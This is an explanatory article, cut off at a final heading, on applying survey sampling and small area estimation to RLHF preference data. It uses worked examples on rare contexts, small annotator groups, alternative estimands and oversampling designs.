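# Collecting preference data for rare situations and small annotator groups with survey sampling and small area estimation

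## How preference data are collected and why rare cases go missing

Preference data record which of several language model responses people choose. Developers use these choices to train the model to give responses that people like, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Collecting preference data resembles running a survey, because a limited number of people judge responses to a limited number of prompts. The main weakness of both is that they yield very little data on rare situations and small groups. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Survey sampling is the theory of how to choose part of a population to learn about the whole. Small area estimation is a family of methods for describing places or groups from which a survey has only a few answers.

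### From a choice to a score

The basic unit of preference data is the comparison, in which an annotator chooses between two responses to the same prompt. Annotators are people who supply comparisons or ratings, usually for pay and through a specialist company. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries and half a million dollars as a small order. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only the choice itself for training. The preferred response is not necessarily a good answer, since both may be wrong.

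*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey paper for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

To get from such choices to a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward, a number r that stands for its quality, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

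P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ(r(A) − r(B)). When the rewards are equal, the chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks A, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, defines it this way. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

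A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to score a response to a prompt. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with a layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison they compute a loss, a penalty for predicting badly:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, this training is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high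 rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to DPO, that uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and β for the strength of the penalty. The language model π that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

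r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this expression can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The last term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves a loss function expressed in the language model's own probabilities, and minimising it makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

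Both routes minimise an average over comparisons, so a rare kind of comparison that makes up 0.5% of the data has 0.5% of the weight. In their standard form, neither takes as input which annotator made the choice.

### Samples, bias and variance

The target population is the set of people and situations that the data are meant to represent, and the comparisons collected are a sample from it. Any figure computed from the sample, such as how often annotators choose the franker of two responses, is an estimate of the same figure for the population.

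Estimates go wrong in two ways. Bias is the gap between the true figure and the average estimate over many repetitions of the same sampling procedure. A survey on health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will find too many insured people, and ten times as many waiting rooms will not help. Variance measures how much the estimate would jump about from one repetition to the next: it is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Its square root is the standard error, which is easier to read because it has the same units as the estimate. For a share p estimated from n independent answers,

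standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This is largest at p = 0.5. Variance, unlike bias, shrinks as the sample grows, but halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

### Rare contexts, small groups, and both at once

A context is a kind of situation in which people use the model, such as questions about end-of-life care. Some important contexts are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about ten of the first kind and two of the second.

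Small annotator groups pose a different problem. Their members may use the model for all the ordinary tasks, and a random sample will include them in every common context, but only in small numbers.

The two kinds of rarity multiply. Suppose, in an invented example used from here on, that a developer collects 20,000 comparisons. The prompts are a random sample of what users ask, and a different randomly chosen member of the target population judges each pair of responses. Questions about end-of-life care make up 0.5% of prompts. Group B makes up 4% of the population and asks about end-of-life care as often as anyone else. A cell is the set of comparisons that combine one context with one annotator group, such as end-of-life care questions judged by group B.

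| Comparisons | Expected number | Standard error of a share, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 0.004 |
| From group B, any context | 800 | 0.018 |
| On end-of-life care, any annotator | 100 | 0.05 |
| On end-of-life care, from group B | 4 | 0.25 |

Taken separately, the context and the group can each be estimated, since 100 comparisons give a rough picture and 800 a fairly good one. The four comparisons expected where they overlap give almost no information, because an interval of two standard errors either side of one half runs from 0 to 1. If 70% of group B would choose the franker response, there is still about a 35% chance that four of its members would fail to show a majority for it. The cell may also hold fewer than four comparisons, and in about one collection in eleven it would hold one or none.

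The sampling in the example is fair, and the estimate from four answers is unbiased. To reduce the cell's standard error to 0.05 by the same method, the developer would need 100 comparisons in that cell and therefore 500,000 in total, which is why survey designers deliberately sample rare strata at higher rates.

### What training does with a thin cell

A reward model generalises across cells instead of estimating each one separately, so what it learns from 19,900 other comparisons, some of them about illness or grief, may carry over well to end-of-life care. Rarity does harm when preferences in the rare case differ from what the rest of the data would predict.

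When rare cases do differ from common ones, the usual summary figures barely show it. A reward model that predicts 75% of choices correctly everywhere except in the rare context, where it does no better than chance, has an overall accuracy of 74.9%.

Group B faces a further difficulty because the reward model has no input for the annotator, so it fits a single reward gap to everyone's choices. Suppose group B chooses the franker response on end-of-life care 25% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 70% of the time. About 68% of the pooled choices then favour frankness, and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.76. Without group B it would be 0.85, while group B's choices alone correspond to a gap of −1.10, which favours the less frank response. Half a million random comparisons would show the developer fairly well what group B prefers, but the pooled gap would stay at 0.76 because the group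 would still supply 4% of the choices. More data of the same kind therefore improves the measurement of a small group's preferences without giving the group more influence over the model.

A preference can also go missing because no response on offer expresses it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) put everyday prompts to 21 language models and drew four responses at a time in the usual way, by independent random sampling. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. Yet in their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences on this dimension varied widely within every country. When they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional-leaning response rose to 60%. They also fine-tuned models on both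 kinds of set, using another language model in place of annotators who held a given set of values. Models trained on the ordinary sets beat the original models at expressing those values little more often than chance, while models trained on the varied sets won 70–90% of the time. Recruiting more people from a small group therefore can't reveal their preference about bluntness if both responses in every pair are equally blunt.

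### PRISM, a dataset that records who answered

Few datasets record who the annotators were, and without that record no one can tell whether a group is missing. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, and that many new projects use judgements from AI models instead.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* is one of the exceptions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They sought samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep the countries with the most active workers from dominating. The participants were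 born in 75 countries.

Each participant first filled in a survey. Its demographic fields cover:

- age, gender, ethnicity and religion
- education, employment and marital status
- English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence

The survey also asked how participants thought an AI model should behave. Most participants then held about six conversations with models from a pool of 21, scoring up to four responses to their opening message on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a pseudonymous profile. The scores can be converted into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

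Kirk and colleagues tabulate the demographics that earlier projects reported, and the contrast is sharp. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, one was Black, and none was 55 or older.

Even so, PRISM includes few people from small groups. It has 31 Muslim participants, 14 who described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab, 8 Indigenous people, 5 Hindus and 4 Sikhs. At the average rate, 31 people would have fewer than 180 conversations in total, across all subjects. The mix of subjects also doesn't match everyday use, because the researchers asked each participant for two conversations about personal values, two about something controversial and two on any subject. All the participants are online crowdworkers, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

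Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how much the choice of annotators matters. They had small samples of participants pick their favourite among the 21 models, then measured how well the winner suited other people. As the samples shrank from 100 people to 10, they became more likely to pick a less popular model because of sampling variance. In the American data, samples of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole population at least as well as those picked by representative samples of 100, but non-white participants fared worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

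*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fitting models to individual users, still describes PRISM as one of the few datasets with the features this work requires. Zhang and colleagues have now released a larger dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The typical annotator in that dataset made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

### The case for survey methods

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the general case for bringing survey methods to training data in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that labelling data closely resembles answering a web survey, and that both need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. On accuracy, they cite an experiment in which annotators marked tweets as hateful or offensive. Annotators flagged more tweets when the two questions were on separate screens,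 as survey research would recommend, and models trained on those labels performed better.

On representation, Eckman and colleagues are concerned about selection bias, which arises when the traits that lead people to take up labelling work also affect the labels they give. If people who sign up are less likely than others to call a text toxic, a model trained on their answers will be less likely to do so too. Eckman and colleagues discuss three remedies. Developers can recruit a more varied pool, though many people have no interest in the work. They can train annotators to label more alike, but this is expensive and, for matters of opinion, removes the differences that a survey is meant to capture. Or they can record annotators' characteristics and weight the answers to match the population. This works only if they record the characteristics that matter, and some crowdworkers give false ones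 to protect their privacy.

The paper also recommends plain wording, pilot tests of the instructions, random ordering of items, and publishing the instructions and information about the annotators. It suggests that future work test weighting, and reports no trial of it on a reward model. Slides by Eckman (2025) describe a procedure for collecting the annotators' characteristics, calculating weights, and replicating training examples accordingly. The 2024 paper leaves open which population the weights should match, but mentions two candidates: the people who regularly use a model and the people it affects.

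## Whose preferences, and in which situations, the data should represent

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter left open which population a preference dataset should match. Survey designers choose this target population before they collect data, along with a sampling frame and an estimand. The sampling frame is the list or channel through which researchers can reach the target population, such as the members of a crowdwork platform. The estimand is the quantity they want to know about that population, such as the average reward gap between two responses.

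Sampling frames miss some of the people the data should represent. Suppose group B makes up 4% of the target population but only 1% of a platform's workers. A random sample of 20,000 comparisons from that platform would contain about 200 from group B instead of 800. A developer who knows both percentages can recruit more of the group or give its answers more weight. Neither method collects data from members of group B who never go online, so the developer has to assume that they would choose as the online members do.

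Most surveys sample only people, but a developer who collects preference data also samples prompts and responses. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model has to generalise from the annotators to a wider population, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from the judged responses to others.

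### Which people

The most obvious target population is the model's users, because they receive its answers and the developer can reach them through the product. The developer has to decide whether to count people or messages. If members of group B sent half as many messages as other users, they would make up 4% of users but supply 2% of messages. A sample of current users also leaves out anyone who stopped using the model because its answers did not suit them.

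The data could instead represent the adult citizens of a country, each with an equal say. Census figures describe this group well, so it is easier to check a sample against them. But many citizens never use the model, and if the model has users in a hundred countries, choosing one country's citizens leaves out users in the others.

A third candidate is the people the answers affect. When a daughter asks whether her father should stop treatment, he bears most of the consequences and may never see the conversation. This population may have the strongest moral claim to be represented. It may also be the hardest to sample, because no list of its members exists, it changes from prompt to prompt, and some members are too ill to compare two responses.

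Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that who should annotate depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the developer, the developer should recruit people who judge as it would. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when they chose annotators. If annotators supply evidence, the choice depends on the subject. A question about a medication dose calls for experts, while a question about what a community finds offensive calls for a representative sample. If annotators have authority to decide, like a small legislature, their claim to that authority rests on random or representative selection, and the developer has to accept their decisions.

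Coyne recommends collecting preference data on different qualities separately. For end-of-life care, a developer could ask palliative doctors whether a stated morphine dose is safe, and ask a representative sample how frank an answer should be. Coyne acknowledges that the developer must still decide how much each collection should count when they conflict.

### Which situations

A random sample of logged prompts weights each context by how often it occurs. Anyone with the logs can check these weights, but they ignore how serious an error is, so an error in a recipe counts as much as an error in advice about a dying parent.

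The alternative is to multiply each context's frequency by the cost of an error there. If an error on end-of-life care costs 50 times as much as an error elsewhere, the context's weight rises from 0.5% to

(0.005 × 50) / (0.005 × 50 + 0.995) = 20%

The reward model that scored 74.9% overall despite failing on the rare context would score 70% with the new weights, which makes the failure visible. However, the cost ratio of 50 behind these weights is a judgement that can't be read from the logs. A ratio of 10 would give the context 5% of the weight, and a ratio of 100 would give it 33%. A developer who publishes results under several ratios at least lets readers see how much the results depend on this judgement.

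### Three estimands

After choosing the people and situations, the developer still has to decide what to calculate. The table applies three possible estimands to the running example, in which group B prefers the less frank response on end-of-life care and everyone else prefers the franker one.

| Estimand | Definition | End-of-life example |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Each group's reward times its population share, added up | A gap of 0.77 for the franker response |
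| Separate values | Each group's own reward | 0.85 for the franker response outside group B, 1.10 for the less frank one inside it |
| Value for the worst-off group | The lowest reward that a response has in any group | The less frank response does better, if each group's two rewards average zero |

The average counts every person equally and gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, but it protects small groups very little. For the average to favour the less frank response, group B's gap would have to be about 20, which means the group would choose that response more than 600 million times for each time it chose the other. The average also doesn't reflect how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, though many people would think the first response fairer.

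Another objection is that a reward gap may not measure how strongly people feel. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap means that someone chooses consistently. They may do so because they care a great deal, or because the difference is trivial but easy to see. Treating the gap as strength of feeling assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in benefit.

Separate values avoid trading one group off against another, and they are the most useful of the three because a developer can compute the other two from them. They also require the most data to estimate, since each group needs enough of its own. If the model can identify which groups a user belongs to, it can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model to do this for a list of groups that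 may overlap. They measure its success by distortion, the average benefit a group would get from the best fixed mix of responses divided by the average benefit it gets from the model, so a score of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that mix. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group had a mean distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. Their guarantee requires a sample that grows only slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

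Separate answers for different types of user are not always desirable. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a model may not know a user's type, and that a single answer may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety.

The value for the worst-off group addresses the complaint that averages overlook minorities, and MaxMin-RLHF, a training method described in a later section, aims to maximize it. But comparisons alone do not define this value, because they determine only differences between rewards within each group. In the table's example, adding 1 to both of group B's rewards would fit the data equally well but make the franker response the better one for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this problem,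 and they regard equal weight for each person as the natural choice. A developer can still use the worst-off criterion by fixing a common zero, for instance by assuming that a refusal to answer is worth the same to everyone, but comparisons cannot test that assumption.

Sampling error also causes problems here, because the group that looks worst off is often just a group with little data. If ten groups were each evenly split between two responses, and each provided four comparisons, there would be a 98% chance that at least one group chose a given response in no more than one of its four comparisons.

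### What pooled training estimates

Standard training fits one reward to everyone's choices, and it is natural to assume that the result is the average reward. It need not be. Suppose 80% of people favour response 1 by a gap of 0.8, and 20% favour response 2 by a gap of 4. People in the majority choose response 1 69% of the time, and people in the minority do so 1.8% of the time. Response 1 therefore wins

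0.8 × 0.690 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 55.6%

of comparisons, and the pooled reward model gives it a lead of 0.22. The average reward gap is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.16, which favours response 2.

This happens because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps. A gap of 4 already produces nearly unanimous choices, so stronger feelings barely change the data. If the minority's gap were 10 instead of 4, response 1 would still win 55% of comparisons, but the average gap would fall to −1.36. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same effect as a hidden weighting. When rewards are linear in a text's features and the differences in those features follow a normal distribution, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, so people who waver count for more than people who are sure.

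In the end-of-life example, however, the pooled gap is 0.76 and the true average is 0.77. Even a perfect estimate of the average would hardly change what group B receives, so group B's problem comes from the choice of estimand.

When a prompt has more than two possible responses, training on pooled data ranks them by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to another one drawn at random from those in the dataset. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rewards broad acceptability, which can be a virtue but can also favour bland answers. In a hypothetical example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium ones beat each of them in 50.3% of comparisons,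 so training on the pooled data favours medium summaries.

The Borda score depends on which alternatives a response is compared with, so it also depends on how the developer sampled the responses. Shirali and colleagues tested how much this could matter on 1,519 Pew survey questions, treating the answer options as responses, with rewards estimated for each group of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. Collecting more data does not remove this effect, but the average reward does not depend on how often each option appears. The effect can occur even when every response is present, unlike the problem Zhang and colleagues identified, in which data can miss a preference because no response expresses it.

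### What it takes to learn the average

A better formula cannot fix the 80/20 example if each person supplies one anonymous comparison. Imagine a second population in which everyone favours response 1 by a gap of 0.22. Response 1 would again win 55.6% of comparisons, but here it would also have the higher average reward. The two populations produce identical data, yet the right answer is response 2 in the first and response 1 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two types of people and two responses, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

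A formula in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) implies that if nobody's reward gap can exceed 4, no method using one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 48% of the best achievable average benefit. This is a worst case over all possible populations, and the loss may be much smaller in real ones.

Linking answers from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. Suppose each person judges the 80/20 pair twice, independently. In the population where everyone is alike, 31% would choose response 1 both times. In the divided population, 38% would, because the same people keep choosing it. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how widely people's rewards differ, then correct the DPO loss for that variation. Their method doesn't need anyone to answer the same question twice, since a model trained on pairs of different questions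 can predict how often the same person would choose a response both times. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of types.

The correction is only approximate. In a small simulation with three types of people, it moved the trained model towards the responses with the highest average reward, which ordinary DPO had missed. But it doesn't fix the 80/20 example. If training starts from equal rewards, the corrected loss converges to a gap of about 0.32 in favour of response 1, which is further from the true average than the uncorrected result. The correction accounts for how much opinions vary but not for skew, as when many people slightly prefer one response and a few strongly prefer the other.

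A developer can recover the average gap exactly if every type of person judges every pair. In panels with four members from the majority and one from the minority, all five choose response 2 in 0.91% of panels and response 1 in 0.41%. The logarithm of the ratio of 0.41 to 0.91 is −0.8, exactly five times the average gap of −0.16. The developer can therefore calculate the average from the unanimous panels, but has to discard the other 98.7%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on such panels and reaches the right answer must ignore every panel whose members disagree.

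They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on a public dataset relabelled by three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained models. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest learning a separate reward for each type and relabelling the data with the average of these rewards. A survey statistician would likewise estimate each group and then combine the estimates. This works only if the developer can estimate each group's reward, which is difficult for group B because it has only four comparisons.

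### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues add an assumption instead of more data. Their sign estimator replaces the usual loss with the number of comparisons that the reward model puts in the wrong order, counting narrow and wide misses equally. This number is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so in practice they use a smooth curve that becomes steeper as training proceeds.

The method assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, the majority in every comparison prefers the option with the higher average reward, so ranking by average reward makes the fewest mistakes. Developers can use the method without recording who answered, and can add it to an existing training pipeline by changing the loss.

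Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator by having GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 people, based on their answers to a long questionnaire, and judge 43,834 pairs of responses. Standard training disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted annotators into two, three or five types. The simulated people's preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator tolerates some departure from it. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator again predicted preferences more accurately than standard training.

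The 80/20 example is too asymmetric for the sign estimator. Most people lie 0.96 above the average gap, and the rest lie 3.84 below it. Response 1 wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator selects it, just as standard training does. A small group with strong and unusual preferences creates this kind of asymmetry. The sign estimator may represent the population as a whole better, but it doesn't protect such a group.

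### Maximal lotteries

Standard training and the sign estimator both give each response a score, which ranks the responses in a single order, but majority preferences don't always fit one. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or mix of responses would beat it on average. If the three majorities are the same size, it gives each response a one-third chance.

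*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to training language models, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit. In a simulation with three colours, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that a model trained this way named each colour about a third of the time, while one trained with standard RLHF converged on a single colour.

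*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) uses lotteries to rank whole models. Leaderboards such as LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two models, usually fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model. A maximal lottery would instead yield a small set of top models, each with a probability. Adding a near-copy of a model can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, while adding an exact copy to a maximal lottery only splits the original's probability between the two.

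Lotteries do not by themselves protect minorities, because a response or model that beats every rival by majority vote gets all the probability. Response 1 therefore wins the 80/20 example again. On LMArena's pooled votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the probability, although it did noticeably less well with users who wrote in some languages. Khalaf and colleagues also show that a small change in the mix of groups can shift the lottery sharply, so the choice of target population matters even more.

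Their remedy is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible group shares. On LMArena, it spread the probability over four models. As they widened the range, the win rate on held-out votes rose in the worst-served language group and fell slightly in the best-served groups.

In the end-of-life example, an ordinary maximal lottery always gives the franker response, which wins only 25% of comparisons in group B. With the widest range, the robust lottery gives that response 44% of the time, and the lottery's answers win at least 39% of comparisons in either group, whichever response they face. These figures would be the same if group B made up 0.4% of the population instead of 4%, because the widest range allows for any shares. A narrower range ties the result more closely to the population, and how narrow to make it is again a decision about how much a small group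 should count.

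## Drawing more comparisons from rare contexts and small groups

However a developer decides to count group B, it first needs to know what the group prefers, and it can't learn that from four comparisons on end-of-life care. Stratified sampling lets the developer choose how many comparisons to collect from each part of the population. The developer divides the whole population into non-overlapping strata and draws a separate sample from each. In the running example, prompts about end-of-life care form one stratum and all other prompts form another.

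A proportionate sample takes the same fraction of every stratum, so end-of-life care gets 100 of the 20,000 comparisons. A disproportionate sample takes different fractions, and oversampling means giving a stratum a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. To estimate an overall average from either kind of sample, the developer multiplies each stratum's average by its population share and adds the results. Cochran (1977) proves in *Sampling Techniques* that this estimate is unbiased if the estimate within every stratum is unbiased. Oversampling therefore does not bias the overall average, as long as the developer knows the population shares and weights by them.

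### The best sample for one overall average

Let W be a stratum's share of the population, S the standard deviation of individual answers within it, n the number of comparisons it supplies and c the cost of each one. If the sample is a small part of the population, the stratum adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall average. For a given budget, the total variance is lowest when

n is proportional to W × S / √c

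One more comparison in a stratum lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². At the best allocation, an extra dollar lowers the variance equally in every stratum, since otherwise the developer could lower it further by moving money between strata. W²S²/(n²c) is therefore equal across strata, which makes n proportional to WS/√c. When costs are equal, the allocation depends only on each stratum's size and standard deviation, and statisticians call it Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman.

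The rule heavily oversamples a stratum that varies much more than the rest. Cochran gives the example of estimating the total population of 64 American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities form one stratum, and their populations have nearly ten times the variance of the other 48. The standard error is 2.4 million people with a simple random sample, 1.4 million with a proportionate sample, and 1.0 million with 12 cities from each stratum, which is almost exactly the Neyman allocation.

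Variability differs much less between contexts when the data are choices between two responses. If a share p of annotators choose the franker response, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an even split and still 0.3 when 90% choose the same way. Suppose annotators split evenly on end-of-life care and agree 90% of the time everywhere else, an assumption that favours the rare context. Neyman allocation would then give end-of-life care 166 comparisons instead of 100, and the variance of the overall average would fall by 0.2%. If those comparisons also cost four times as much because the prompts are hard to find, the context's share of the sample would drop to 0.4%, less than its share of prompts.

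A developer who wants only one overall average therefore has almost no reason to oversample a rare context. Wanting separate estimates is a better reason. Cochran advises treating each subdivision as a population in its own right if the survey needs results of known precision for it. High stakes can also justify oversampling, because W is the weight that a stratum has in the average the developer wants to estimate. Under the earlier ratio, where an error on end-of-life care counts 50 times as much as an error elsewhere, the context gets 20% of the weight. With equal sampling costs and standard deviations, the rule then assigns it 4,000 comparisons. A ratio of about 22 would give it 2,000.

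### Power allocation

The developer could estimate both strata equally well by collecting 10,000 of the 20,000 comparisons from each, but this would nearly double the variance of the overall average. Power allocation is a compromise that makes each stratum's sample size proportional to its population size raised to a power q. Setting q to 1 gives a proportionate sample, and setting it to 0 gives equal samples. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) describes the full version, in which the sample size also depends on each stratum's standard deviation relative to its mean.

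The table shows the simple version for the running example. The design effect is the variance of the overall average divided by the variance it would have under a simple random sample of the same size. The calculation here assumes that answers vary equally in both strata.

| q | Comparisons on end-of-life care | Standard error for that context, at worst | Design effect for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
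| 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1,324 | 0.014 | 1.06 |
| 0.415 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.98 |

These figures depend on how the developer divides the other prompts into contexts. If they formed 20 contexts of equal size, a q of 0.5 would give end-of-life care only 312 comparisons. The choice of q is also a judgement about how much the small strata matter. *Sample size calculation for small-area estimation* (Longford, 2006) makes this judgement explicit by requiring the survey designer to state each area's priority before calculating any sample sizes.

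In a review of work on small areas, Molefe (2022) notes that some optimal designs give the smallest areas no sample. This can be reasonable when a statistical model estimates those areas from data on the others. Keto and Pahkinen tested several allocations by using such a model to estimate the prices of 9,815 flats in 14 Finnish areas from samples of 112. The allocation with the lowest average error took no flats from the two smallest areas, where prices happened to be close to the overall average. But in Helsinki, the average price was more than three times the overall average. The same allocation took seven flats there and had a typical error of 23% for the city, while power allocation with a q of 0.5 took 14 and had an error of 16%. Group B is more like Helsinki because the rest of the data predict its preferences badly, so it needs its own sample.

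### What the example gains and loses

Suppose the developer gives end-of-life care 2,000 of the 20,000 comparisons and assigns 500 of those to group B. In the overall average, the context's 10% of the sample has to count as 0.5%, and the other 90% as 99.5%. The design effect is

0.005² / 0.1 + 0.995² / 0.9 = 1.10

The effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the design effect, or about 18,200. Oversampling therefore reduces the precision of the overall average by as much as losing about 1,800 comparisons would. Weighting group B back to 4% within the context changes the effective sample size very little, because the whole context contributes little to the overall average.

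| Estimate | Standard error with a random sample | Standard error with oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all contexts | 0.0035 | 0.0037 |
| Group B, all contexts | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Everyone, end-of-life care | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Group B, end-of-life care | 0.25 | 0.022 |

The last figure assumes that 500 different people make the choices. If 25 people make 20 comparisons each, as in the plan costed below, the standard error will be larger.

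Training on the raw comparisons would give end-of-life care 10% of the weight, as if errors there mattered 22 times as much as elsewhere. Group B would supply 25% of the choices in that context instead of 4%, and the pooled reward gap would fall from 0.76 to 0.35. The franker response would still get the higher reward, and weighting the group back to its population share would return the gap to 0.76.

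### Finding the prompts and the people

Kalton (2009), in *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, points out that oversampling is fairly simple when the sampling frame identifies members of the rare group and much harder when it doesn't. A log of user prompts doesn't label the ones about end-of-life care, so if they make up 0.5% of the log, finding 2,000 means screening 400,000 prompts. Social surveys have worked on a similar scale. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, mention a British survey of disabled people that began by sending questionnaires to 250,000 households.

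Group B makes up 4% of the population, so a developer would have to screen an average of 625 people to recruit 25 from the group. On a platform where the group makes up 1% of workers, the average rises to 2,500. At the 4% share, a developer who screened exactly 625 people would have nearly an even chance of finding fewer than 25, and would have to screen about 850 to be 95% sure of finding at least 25.

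The developer can run the two searches separately because it can show any prompt to any annotator. If it used only end-of-life prompts written by members of group B, it would need 2.5 million logged prompts to find 500. The drawback of separate searches is that group B may ask about the subject differently from other people. Zhang and colleagues also caution that people may apply different criteria when they judge answers to someone else's question.

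Screening people for a rare trait is sensitive to small errors. If 1% of those outside group B wrongly said they belonged to it, perhaps to qualify for paid work, the 625 people screened would include six false members alongside the 25 real ones. About a fifth of the people identified as group B would then not belong to it. Kalton and Anderson warn that such errors build up when several characteristics define a group, because people can misreport each one.

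Knowing where a group is concentrated can make recruitment cheaper. Suppose one part of the workforce contains 10% of all workers and half of group B, so that the group makes up 20% of that part and 2.2% of the rest. By Kalton and Anderson's formulas, the developer should screen the first part at three times the rate of the second. If screening accounts for nearly all the cost, this lowers the variance of group B's average by 20% for the same money. The gain shrinks when interviewing a member costs much more than screening someone out. Kalton and Anderson conclude that this kind of oversampling brings large gains only when the oversampled parts have a high concentration of the rare group and also contain much of it. A small website where half the workers belonged to group B would help little if most of the group worked elsewhere.

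### Screening prompts with a classifier

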